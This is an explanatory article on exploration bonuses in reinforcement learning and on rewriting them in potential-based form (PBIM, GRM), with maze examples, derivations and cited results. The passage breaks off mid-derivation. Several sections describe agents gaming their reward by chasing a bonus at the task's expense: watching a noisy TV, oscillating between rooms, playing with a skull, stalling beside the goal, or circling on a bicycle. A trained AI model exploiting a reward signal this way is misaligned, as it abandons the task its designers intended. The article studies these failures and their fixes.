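# Converting intrinsic exploration bonuses into potential-based form

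## What are exploration bonuses and potential-based rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a stream of numbers that the designer chooses to express the task. When those numbers are almost always zero, the agent has little to learn from, so designers often add an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for novelty, surprise or reaching rarely visited states. Much of the literature calls the bonus intrinsic reward and the task reward extrinsic reward. An agent can learn to collect the bonus at the expense of the task. Potential-based reward shaping, which dates from 1999, adds reward in a form that provably doesn't change which behaviour is best. Conversion methods such as potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) rewrite an exploration bonus in that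 form.

### Reinforcement learning in a five-cell maze

Take a maze of five cells:

```
S --- J --- C --- G
      |
      D
```

The agent starts at S and finishes at G. J is a junction, C is a piece of corridor, and D is a dead end. The *state* describes the agent's situation, which here is just the cell it is in. The *actions* are moves north, south, east and west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. An *episode* is one run through the maze, from S until the agent reaches G or time runs out. The task reward at step $t$, written $R_t$, is 1 for the step into G and 0 for every other step.

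The standard model of such a problem, the Markov decision process, assumes that the reward for a step depends only on the state $s$ that the agent left, the action $a$ that it took and the state $s'$ that it reached. The reward is therefore usually written $R(s,a,s')$. It doesn't depend on how the agent got to $s$ or when it takes the step, and this assumption causes trouble later on.

To compare policies one needs a single number per episode. The *return* adds up the rewards and counts later ones for less:

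$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the episode and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the direct route S, J, C, G earns $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A detour through D takes two more steps and earns $0.9^4$, about 0.66.

The *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. Under the optimal policy it is 1 at C, 0.9 at J and 0.81 at S. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. At J, the optimal Q-value is 0.9 for going east and $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$ for going south into the dead end. An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action with the highest optimal Q-value. Any change that preserves the ranking of actions by optimal Q-value therefore preserves the optimal policies, and nearly every proof about safe bonuses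 relies on this fact.

The agent knows none of these numbers at the start. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, begins with guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the gap between the current guess and a slightly better-informed one, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. Many newer algorithms adjust the policy directly and also train a *critic*, usually a neural network, to estimate future return. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes that action more likely.

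Suppose that every guess starts at zero. No update changes anything until the agent first wanders into G, and in Q-learning that first visit corrects only the value of going east from C. This delay hardly matters with five cells, but it matters more in larger environments. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Even an optimal policy needs about 350 steps from the farthest room, and an agent that moves at random may never reach the reward. Q-learning converges on the right values only if the agent keeps visiting every combination of state and action. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this condition with the weak exploration of many existing algorithms.

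### The main kinds of bonus

The agent trains on $R_t + F_t$, where $R_t$ is the task reward and $F_t$ is the bonus at step $t$. Designers usually multiply the bonus by a scaling factor, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows that factor to shrink during training.

The simplest bonuses depend on how often the agent has visited a state. If $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$, with $\beta$ a constant, is large in new states and shrinks as they become familiar. The bonus uses a square root because statistical uncertainty about what an action does shrinks at that rate as the agent tries it more often.

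Counting breaks down when the agent sees the world as images, because almost no image recurs exactly and nearly every count stays at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They used a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability on the strength of the images it has already processed. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model learns from it and $\rho'$ the probability afterwards. If the model were a plain table of counts, these would equal $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, where $\hat n$ is the total number of observations. Solving for the count gives

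$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A state seen once in ten observations has $\rho = 1/10$ and $\rho' = 2/11$, so the formula gives 1. For images the model generalises, so a new image that resembles earlier ones gets a positive pseudo-count. With a bonus proportional to $(\hat N + 0.01)^{-1/2}$, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game on which most earlier agents had average scores close to zero.

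A different family pays for surprise. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) of Pathak and colleagues trains a network to predict what the agent will observe next, given the current observation and the action, and pays the agent the prediction error:

$$F_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here $\eta$ is a scaling factor, $\phi$ is a compressed description of the observation, and $\hat\phi$ is the prediction of $\phi$. If ICM predicted raw pixels instead, the agent would keep earning a bonus for watching leaves move in a breeze, because their motion never becomes predictable. ICM therefore learns $\phi$ through a second task, in which a network predicts the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Leaves don't help with that prediction, so this training does not push the network to encode them.

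Random network distillation (RND) computes a bonus without predicting the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a second network, whose random weights never change, on the observations that the agent meets. The bonus is the trained network's error, which is small on familiar observations, because the network has practiced on them, and large on new ones. Because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, RND removes one cause of the noisy TV problem, in which a source of pure randomness keeps a prediction-error bonus high indefinitely.

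### Why a bonus is not an ordinary reward

Suppose we add the count bonus to the maze, with $\beta = 1$ and each arrival included in the count. The first step from J down into D gives a bonus of 1, the second gives 0.71, and the fourth gives 0.5. No function $R(s,a,s')$ can describe this bonus, because it changes even though the state, action and next state are the same each time. Similarly, if one agent has entered D a hundred times and another never has, the same move south from J gives the first agent about 0.1 and the second 1. Because the bonus depends on the agent's history, an agent that observes only its current cell sees the reward for a given move change as training goes on. Such a reward is called *nonstationary*.

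*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) describes the same problem in the other bonuses. Pseudo-counts, ICM and RND depend on an auxiliary model that the agent does not observe and whose weights change with every round of training. The paper illustrates the problem with a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. If the state does not include the parity of the step, no policy that depends only on the state can be optimal, because the best action alternates and the agent cannot tell odd steps from even ones. A count bonus also changes in a way the state does not show, but the pattern is more complicated.

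They fix this by giving the agent the missing information. In the maze, the state would become the cell plus the five visit counts, so the bonus would again be a function of the state. This makes the set of states much larger, but agents in their experiments explored better with the added information. The change removes the nonstationarity but not the conflict between the bonus and the task, because the agent still trains on the sum of the two rewards.

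Drifting bonuses can also leave the agent with outdated value estimates. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus for reaching a new area persists in the Q-estimates after the area has stopped being new. Burda and colleagues gave each reward stream its own critic, partly because the bonus changes during training while the task reward stays fixed. To their surprise, separate critics did no better than a single one when both streams ended with the episode.

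### Potential-based shaping

*Reward shaping* means adding reward to guide a learner, and it has sometimes produced unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016) quotes the best-known example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

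Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign to every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, in any way at all. Then for each step from $s$ to $s'$ add the reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A potential-based reward is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a topography laid over the states. The agent gains reward when it moves uphill and loses reward when it comes back down.

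A deliberately bad choice of potential shows the mechanism best. In the maze, let $\Phi$ be 1 at S, 2 at J, 3 at C, 0 at G and a tempting 5 in the dead end. Stepping from J into D now pays $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$, more than the whole task is worth. The step back out pays $0.9 \times 2 - 5 = -3.2$. Here are the shaping rewards for both routes, each already discounted by the time at which it arrives:

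| Step | Direct route | Route through D |
|---|---|---|
| S to J | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| J to D | – | 2.25 |
| D to J | – | −2.59 |
| J to C | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| C to G | −2.43 | −1.97 |
| **Total** | **−1.00** | **−1.00** |

Both totals equal minus the potential of the starting cell. Writing out the sum for any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ shows why:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

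Each intermediate potential appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the powers of $\gamma$ match, so the pair cancels. This is a telescoping sum, and it leaves only $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. In a problem that runs forever, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$.

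Since this holds along every possible sequence, it also holds on average, whatever policy the agent follows and however random the environment is. Start the sum at state $s$ with action $a$, and the Q-function of the shaped problem is

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The correction depends on the state but not on the action $a$, so it lowers the Q-value of every action at J by 2. The optimal Q-values of east and south were 0.9 and 0.729; with shaping they become −1.1 and −1.271. East is still better by the same margin, even though the agent receives 2.5 for going south. The shaped problem and the original therefore have the same optimal policies, a property called *policy invariance*. The identity holds for every policy, not just optimal ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal for one problem falls short of optimal by the same amount in the other.

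Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any transformation that lacks the potential-based form may produce suboptimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor. A designer who knows more about the environment may have other options.

Invariance means that the best policy stays the same, but the choice of potential still affects how soon the agent finds it. A potential of 5 in the dead end will draw an untrained agent there repeatedly before it learns about the penalty for leaving. If $\Phi$ instead equaled the optimal value function, every correct step in the maze would yield a combined reward of exactly 0, every mistake would yield less (−0.171 for the step from J into D), and the agent would only have to look one step ahead. Nobody has the optimal value function in advance, but rough approximations to it make useful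 potentials.

### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 result assumes that $\Phi$ stays fixed while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed that assumption by attaching a time to each potential:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in $s$, and $t'$ the time at which it arrived in $s'$. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the same number that was added when it entered. If the designer changed the potential of J while the agent was there and subtracted the new value, the terms would no longer cancel. With the original value they cancel as before, and the Q-function shifts by $-\Phi(s,t)$, which again does not depend on the action. Some earlier literature held that the potential must converge before the agent can. To refute this, Devlin and Kudenko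 ran Q-learning in a maze whose shortest solution takes 41 steps and drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a cell. A second version drew potentials that tended to be higher farther from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agents learned the 41-step route under both schemes, though more slowly than agents without shaping. The experiment tested whether shaping is safe when the potentials are useless or misleading, in a maze small enough for a table of Q-values. Wiewiora had shown that fixed potentials have the same effect as starting Q-learning from different initial Q-values, but this equivalence does not extend to changing potentials, because initial values cannot account for later changes.

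### Episodes that end

The other remaining issue is the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which disappears only if the process never stops. Episodes do stop, and the final state depends on the agent's actions. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent in a state of potential 0 chooses between two exits. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit yields $1000\gamma$ and the second yields $100 + 10\gamma$. For any $\gamma$ above 10/99, roughly 0.1, the agent does better to take the exit with no task reward, even though the added reward is potential-based.

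Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero at whatever state the episode ends in, as the five-cell maze already does with $\Phi(\text{G}) = 0$. The two exits then yield 0 and 100, as they should. The rule also covers episodes that end because time runs out, where any state may be the last. A state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary potential in another that passes through it. An earlier proposal, to zero the *shaping reward* on the last step, does not work, because the same unequal potentials could be assigned to the states one step before the exits and cause the same problem. When the final potential is zero, the shaping reward on the last step is minus the potential of the state the agent leaves, which is why stepping from C to G gives −3 (−2.43 after discounting, on the direct route). The argument also holds for potentials that change with time.

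### Where the two ideas fail to meet

None of the bonuses described above has the potential-based form. In the first episode in the maze, when every cell is new, the count bonus gives a discounted total of 2.71 on the direct route and 3.86 on the route through D. The route through D earns more because the agent receives a bonus for entering the dead end and another for returning to J, and no later step subtracts them. The extra 1.15 far exceeds the 0.15 of task return that the agent loses by taking the detour. Under potential-based shaping, both routes would have the same total discounted bonus.

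There is also no obvious potential from which to derive such a bonus. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee concerns a fixed potential, whereas novelty bonuses typically fall as states become familiar. A time-dependent potential can also fall, but Devlin and Kudenko wrote theirs as a function of the state and the time, and two agents in the same cell at the same time can have quite different histories. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) observe in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the bonuses in use almost never fit the format $R(s,a,s')$. They depend on visit counts or network weights, and therefore on everything the agent has done since training began.

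## How does an exploration bonus pull an agent away from its task?

Training an agent on the sum of a task reward and a bonus can fail in several ways. The bonus may change the optimum, so that the policy with the highest combined return is not the best policy for the task and even perfect training produces the wrong behaviour. Or the optimum may stay the same, but the agent takes far longer to find it because it keeps pursuing the bonus. The bonus may also reward noise, in which case the agent spends time on it without learning anything useful. A single experiment often shows more than one of these failures, but the distinction matters because policy invariance rules out only the changed optimum.

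### The noisy TV

Suppose an agent receives a bonus for failing to predict what it will observe next, and one room contains a television that jumps to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The next channel stays unpredictable however often the agent presses. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) explains why better learning doesn't eliminate this bonus. If the bonus is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to the observation that followed, then even with a perfect model the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness. A television with $k$ equally likely channels therefore yields $\log k$ per press indefinitely. The paper's own agents used squared prediction error, for which the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes and the bonus levels off at the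 variance around that average.

The researchers tested the idea in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal. It can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it gets a task reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With only the task reward, an agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies, never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an additional action that changed the channel.

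They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", although agents that trained for long enough sometimes came to collect the task reward consistently. They show the effect in learning curves, which in this paper usually average three runs, but don't put a number on the delay. Other accounts are starker. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent as learning to switch channels forever instead of moving, and leaves out the runs that recovered.

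One of the two bonuses in the experiment measured its errors on the kind of learned features that ICM uses. These features should leave out things like leaves moving in a breeze, but they still include the television because it responds to the agent. A change of channel is good evidence that the agent pressed the button, so a network that learns to infer the agent's actions does better if it encodes the screen.

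The maze was artificial, and its designers built it because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games. The problem appeared in games soon afterwards. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation. The games used sticky actions, which means that the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the prediction-error agent ended up oscillating between two rooms. Near the boundary, no model can predict for certain whether one more step will carry the agent across, so the bonus there never runs out. This agent's final score averaged 400, against 2,497 for PPO with no bonus and 8,152 for RND. In *Private Eye*, where the researchers observed similar behaviour, the corresponding averages were 33, 105 and 8,666. Forbes and colleagues mention another natural case, an agent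 learning to play *Pokémon*, in which the game's bush graphics acted as the television.

A better bonus can remove much of this problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a test in MiniGrid, a family of small gridworlds. Without a television, an agent rewarded for prediction error visited more states than an agent with no bonus. The prediction-error agent visited far fewer when one of its actions switched on a noisy television. An agent whose bonus accounted for the estimated irreducible noise was almost unaffected.

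### Dancing with skulls

RND is another bonus that avoids the television problem. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar observations in training, randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that misses the best fit. Only the first is related to novelty. RND eliminates randomness by using a fixed target, and it also eliminates the third cause because the trained network can represent that target.

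However, the RND agent often settled into playing with dangerous objects once it had collected all the task reward that it knew how to get reliably. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, which keeps their bonus high. The agent's design may also have contributed. Its bonus return continues past "game over", partly to keep it from becoming too averse to risk, so dying reduces that return less.

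This observation comes from watching the agent play, and nobody measured how much the habit hurt performance. The effect may have been small, since the habit began after the agent had taken the rewards within its reach, and RND had the best average score in the comparison. But the example shows that a bonus without a noise problem can still reward behaviour unrelated to the task.

### Waiting beside the goal

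An exploration bonus can change which policy is optimal, and this is easiest to see in a gridworld with no randomness. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) analyse the bonus $\alpha/n(s)$, where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited its current state within the episode and $\alpha$ sets the scale. They describe the resulting behaviour as procrastination.

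Suppose that the agent is one step from a goal worth 1 and has now spent $n$ time steps on its current tile. If it walks in, it gets 1. If it first wastes a step, say by turning on the spot, it gets $\alpha/(n+1)$ for another visit to the tile and then a goal worth only $\gamma$. Wasting the step pays when $\alpha/(n+1) + \gamma > 1$, or

$$1-\gamma < \frac{\alpha}{n+1}$$

For a delay of $t$ steps the condition becomes

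$$1-\gamma^t < \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k\,\frac{\alpha}{n+k+1}$$

The left side equals $(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k$, so we can compare the two sides term by term. Each further step of waiting brings a smaller bonus but the same proportional loss from discounting. If waiting one step doesn't increase the agent's return, waiting longer doesn't either.

Forbes and colleagues picked three settings of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ for their training runs in DoorKey, a small gridworld with a locked door. Next to the goal they work out as follows:

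| $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Cost of waiting one step | Bonus for waiting at $n = 1, 2, 3, 4$ | Waiting pays at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0025, 0.0017, 0.0013, 0.0010 | never |
| 0.02 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0100, 0.0067, 0.0050, 0.0040 | $n = 1, 2$ |
| 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.0125, 0.0083, 0.0063, 0.0050 | $n = 1, 2, 3$ |

In the middle row, an agent that has just arrived on the tile does best to waste two steps, for a combined return of 1.0067 instead of 1. A third wasted step breaks even. The gain is under one percent, but it makes walking straight to the goal suboptimal, so an agent that trains perfectly will learn to waste the two steps. The thresholds shift farther from the goal, because the goal is worth less from there but waiting also postpones the bonuses along the rest of the path.

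This kind of procrastination is mild because the bonus shrinks with every wasted step, so the agent soon moves on. A source of noise, such as a television, can do much more harm if it gives a constant bonus $b$ per step, because watching it forever is then worth $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 0.01 per step is worth as much as the goal. With a larger bonus, the optimal policy never finishes the task unless there is a time limit.

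### Sixty Atari games

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of how often bonuses hurt in practice, in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added four bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it on 60 Atari games. The bonuses were RND, ICM and two kinds of pseudo-count, one based on the CTS density model. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action. They tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, following common practice, and averaged scores over five runs.

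On that game the bonuses made a huge difference. On the other six games that researchers had classed as hard to explore and sparse in reward, there was no visible advantage over ε-greedy, which won by a clear margin on *Gravitar*. Over the whole collection, the bonuses raised scores on a few games and seemed to lower them by a roughly equal amount on others. After 200 million frames, RND had a lower score than ε-greedy in 34 of the 60 games, and CTS pseudo-counts had a lower score in 41. Many of these gaps are too small to mean much with five runs, but some are large in one direction or the other:

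| Game | ε-greedy, no bonus | RND | CTS pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 |
| Up'n Down | 38,976 | 22,559 | 14,959 |

Tuning on one unusual game might explain the losses, so Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and CTS on five other games. Scores improved on those five, but neither the retuning nor training for a billion frames changed the overall conclusion. The only method that improved on ε-greedy across the collection was NoisyNets, which adds noise to the weights of the agent's network and leaves the reward unchanged. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), connects NoisyNets'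 consistency to the fact that it optimises the true reward, which a bonus can skew.

The study shows that a bonus that helps greatly on one task can hurt performance on another, and that its designer may not know which to expect. It doesn't show that bonuses are useless outside *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it only added them to one strong algorithm, Rainbow. Rainbow replays rare and informative experiences more often than others, which may already provide some of the benefit of a bonus. The study also left out the separate critics and other components of the full RND agent.

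A bonus can also fail when it is nearly the same in every state. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports a lower score on *Q\*bert* with bonuses than without. After a dramatic change in the game's environment, the predictor couldn't adapt quickly, and almost every state received a similar bonus.

A more recent example comes from language models. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a curiosity bonus to the usual reward, a learned estimate of human preference, to make a model's answers more varied. By default, the bonus applies only when the model picks a token (a word or part of one) other than its most likely choice, which happens about 20% of the time. Extending the bonus to every token in a summarisation task left diversity about the same but lowered the alignment quality score from 0.95 to 0.88.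 On a second dataset, quality also fell significantly and diversity did not improve.

### What conversion can and cannot fix

A final score alone isn't enough to tell which failure caused it. In *Chopper Command*, RND may have changed which policy is optimal, or the agent may have been learning the right policy and run out of frames. In the television maze, the runs that recovered suggest slow learning, but an agent that reaches the goal every time may still be watching the screen on the way.

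The distinction matters because converting a bonus to potential-based form fixes some of these failures better than others. The conversion stops the bonus from changing the optimal policy, because later deductions cancel whatever bonus the agent collected by waiting beside the goal. It does not guarantee faster learning, as the misleadingly high potential in the dead end of the five-cell maze showed. It only partly solves the problem of noise. The agent no longer has a long-run reason to keep watching the television, but the bonus still steers it there, and the screen is no more informative than before.

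*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as the extra return that an ideal learner can expect because of what it has observed so far. A prediction-error bonus can reward an agent both for exploring an empty part of a maze and for watching a noisy television. Exploring the maze adds value because it narrows the search, but watching the television adds none because nothing the agent observes there helps it earn more.

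Other bonuses besides prediction error have the same problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a machine whose alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off, and keeping the display running. The display answers button presses with random digits and colours, but the agent already knows the rule that generates them, so it can't learn anything from the display. The example has no task reward. The paper works out exactly which policies maximise each bonus, so poor training can't explain the problem.

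A bonus for surprising observations leads the agent to choose the display at every discount factor between 0 and 1. A count-based bonus does the same when the agent adds up its bonuses over 64 steps or more. A bonus for information gain, which rewards changes in the agent's beliefs about the machine, leads it to inspect at every discount factor in that range. The agent would notice the alarm ringing whether it chose the display or inspection, but only inspection lets it learn at the start whether the alarm will ever ring. Whether the agent learns this therefore depends on the bonus, and a conversion has to work with whatever bonus it is given.

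### Why shrinking is not always a cure

Most exploration bonuses fall as the agent gains experience, and sometimes this is enough to solve the problem. But the count in $\alpha/n(s)$ resets to zero in every episode, so the agent has the same incentive to wait beside the goal in its millionth episode as in its first. If the count ran over the whole of training, that incentive would disappear after a handful of visits.

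Noise never becomes predictable, so a prediction-error bonus for watching it doesn't shrink to zero. Even a bonus that shrinks everywhere can keep rewarding some behaviours more than others. The count-based bonus in the alarm example falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, yet watching the display still earns more of it. A hundred observations of a single kind earn about 18.6 in total, while 25 observations each of four kinds earn about 34.6. An agent that varies its observations therefore collects more bonus, whether or not it learns anything from the variety.

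Normalising the bonus, a standard practice, can also counteract its decline. Burda and colleagues divide the RND bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus return to keep it on a consistent scale. To the extent that this estimate falls with the prediction errors, dividing by it scales the shrinking bonus back up. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such normalisation improves numerical stability but does not account for whether the bonus is informative about the task.

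Forbes and colleagues tested Q-learning agents in cliff walking, a small gridworld in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. The agent with an RND bonus didn't reach the goal, while the agent with no bonus did. The researchers had set the predictor to learn very slowly and multiplied the bonus by 1,000, because the prediction error might otherwise have vanished quickly in such a small world. The experiment shows that a persistent bonus can keep an agent from reaching its goal, but it is poor evidence about RND at ordinary settings.

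In larger environments a bonus may persist without any such help. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* warns that persistent bonuses can keep an agent exploring states and actions it already understands well, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once it understands the local dynamics. A designer can also reduce the scaling factor, by hand or with an automatic tuner, but this weakens the bonus's useful guidance as well as its distracting effect, and in general it doesn't guarantee that the task's optimal policies remain optimal.

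A bonus that fades too early can also hurt performance. When Taïga and colleagues extended training to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard-exploration games levelled off or fell. They suggest that the bonus may collapse once the agent stops making progress, leaving the agent little reason to keep exploring.

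## How is a bonus rewritten as a difference of potentials?

PBIM and GRM start with whatever bonus the designer has chosen and add later deductions that cancel it. Forbes and colleagues presented PBIM at a conference in May 2024, and in a longer paper that October they made it a special case of a larger family, GRM. Both methods leave the measure of novelty unchanged. They convert a bonus based on, for example, a visit count or an RND error into a stream of rewards whose discounted sum is zero in every possible episode.

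### Every bonus already has the right form

Take an episode of $N = 4$ steps, numbered 0 to 3, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and bonuses of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Let $U_t$ be the discounted bonus still to come at step $t$:

$$U_t = \sum_{n=t}^{N-1}\gamma^{n-t}F_n$$

This gives $U_0 = 1.744$, $U_1 = 0.826$, $U_2 = 0.3625$ and $U_3 = 0.125$. After the last step there is nothing left to collect, so $U_4 = 0$. The bonus still to come at any step is the bonus at that step plus the discounted remainder, and therefore

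$$F_t = U_t - \gamma\,U_{t+1}$$

At step 1, for instance, $0.826 - 0.9 \times 0.3625 = 0.5$. Setting $\Phi_t = -U_t$ turns the right-hand side into $\gamma\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t$, which is the potential-based form, without yet changing the bonus.

The algorithm never has to compute this potential, even though $U_t$ depends on bonuses that the agent hasn't received yet. It only needs the difference between successive potentials, which is the bonus $F_t$ that it already has. $U_t$ is the sum along the path that the agent actually takes. Bahrpeyma describes it as an expected return under the current policy, but with expected values the identity would hold only on average.

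Bonuses can cause trouble even though they all have the potential-based form, because the form is no restriction once the potential may depend on anything. Any sequence of rewards, including one that ruins the task, is a difference of potentials in this sense. In the proof by Ng and colleagues, the starting potential was the same whatever the agent did next. Here it is $-U_0$, which depends on the whole episode. In the first episode of the five-cell maze, it is −2.71 if the agent walks directly to the goal and −3.86 if it visits the dead end. Subtracting the starting potential gives back the original bonus, along with the incentive to take the detour.

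Grześ's rule of a zero final potential doesn't help either, because $-U_N$ is already zero and the trouble now comes from the earlier potentials.

### The boundary condition

The counts and network weights used in exploration bonuses depend on every state and action from all training episodes so far. Forbes and colleagues therefore asked what conditions a potential must satisfy if it can depend on that whole history.

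Telescoping works as before. From step $t$ to the end of the episode, the shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{n=t}^{N-1}\gamma^{n-t}\big(\gamma\Phi_{n+1}-\Phi_n\big) = \gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t$$

The average of this sum is what shaping adds to the Q-value of an action. If it adds the same amount to every action that the agent could choose at step $t$, the ranking of the actions stays the same. This gives the *boundary condition*:

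$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t\big] = \Phi'_t \quad\text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

Here $\Phi'_t$ can be any quantity that does not depend on the action $a_t$. The expectation averages over the agent's later choices and over randomness in the environment. The condition must hold at every step because the agent chooses an action at every step. Forbes and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for policy invariance.

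Earlier methods satisfied the condition by making each of its two terms independent of the action $a_t$. Ng and colleagues, and later Devlin and Kudenko, used potentials $\Phi_t$ that $a_t$ cannot affect, and Grześ set $\Phi_N$ to zero. Forbes and colleagues noticed that this is stricter than necessary, because both terms may depend on the action as long as the dependence cancels in their sum.

Harutyunyan, Devlin, Vrancx and Nowé (2015) proposed an earlier conversion that lacks this cancellation. It turns rewards of the form $R(s,a,s')$ into differences of a potential over states, actions and times. Forbes and colleagues describe it as the first conversion that didn't require designing a potential by hand. Its potential depends on the action the agent is choosing. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method preserves the optimal choice of first action in an episode but can make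 later actions suboptimal. The method also relies on a learned value function converging, which may not happen when the bonus keeps changing.

### PBIM pays the bonus and takes it back at the end

If $\Phi_t = -U_t$ at every step before the end, the only potential left to choose is the final one, $\Phi_N$. The left side of the boundary condition is then $\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N + U_t$. PBIM makes this zero at the start of the episode by solving $\gamma^N\Phi_N + U_0 = 0$, which gives

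$$\Phi_N = -\frac{U_0}{\gamma^N}$$

The new value affects only one reward, the one for the last step:

$$F'_{N-1} = \gamma\Phi_N - \Phi_{N-1} = -\frac{U_0}{\gamma^{N-1}} + U_{N-1}$$

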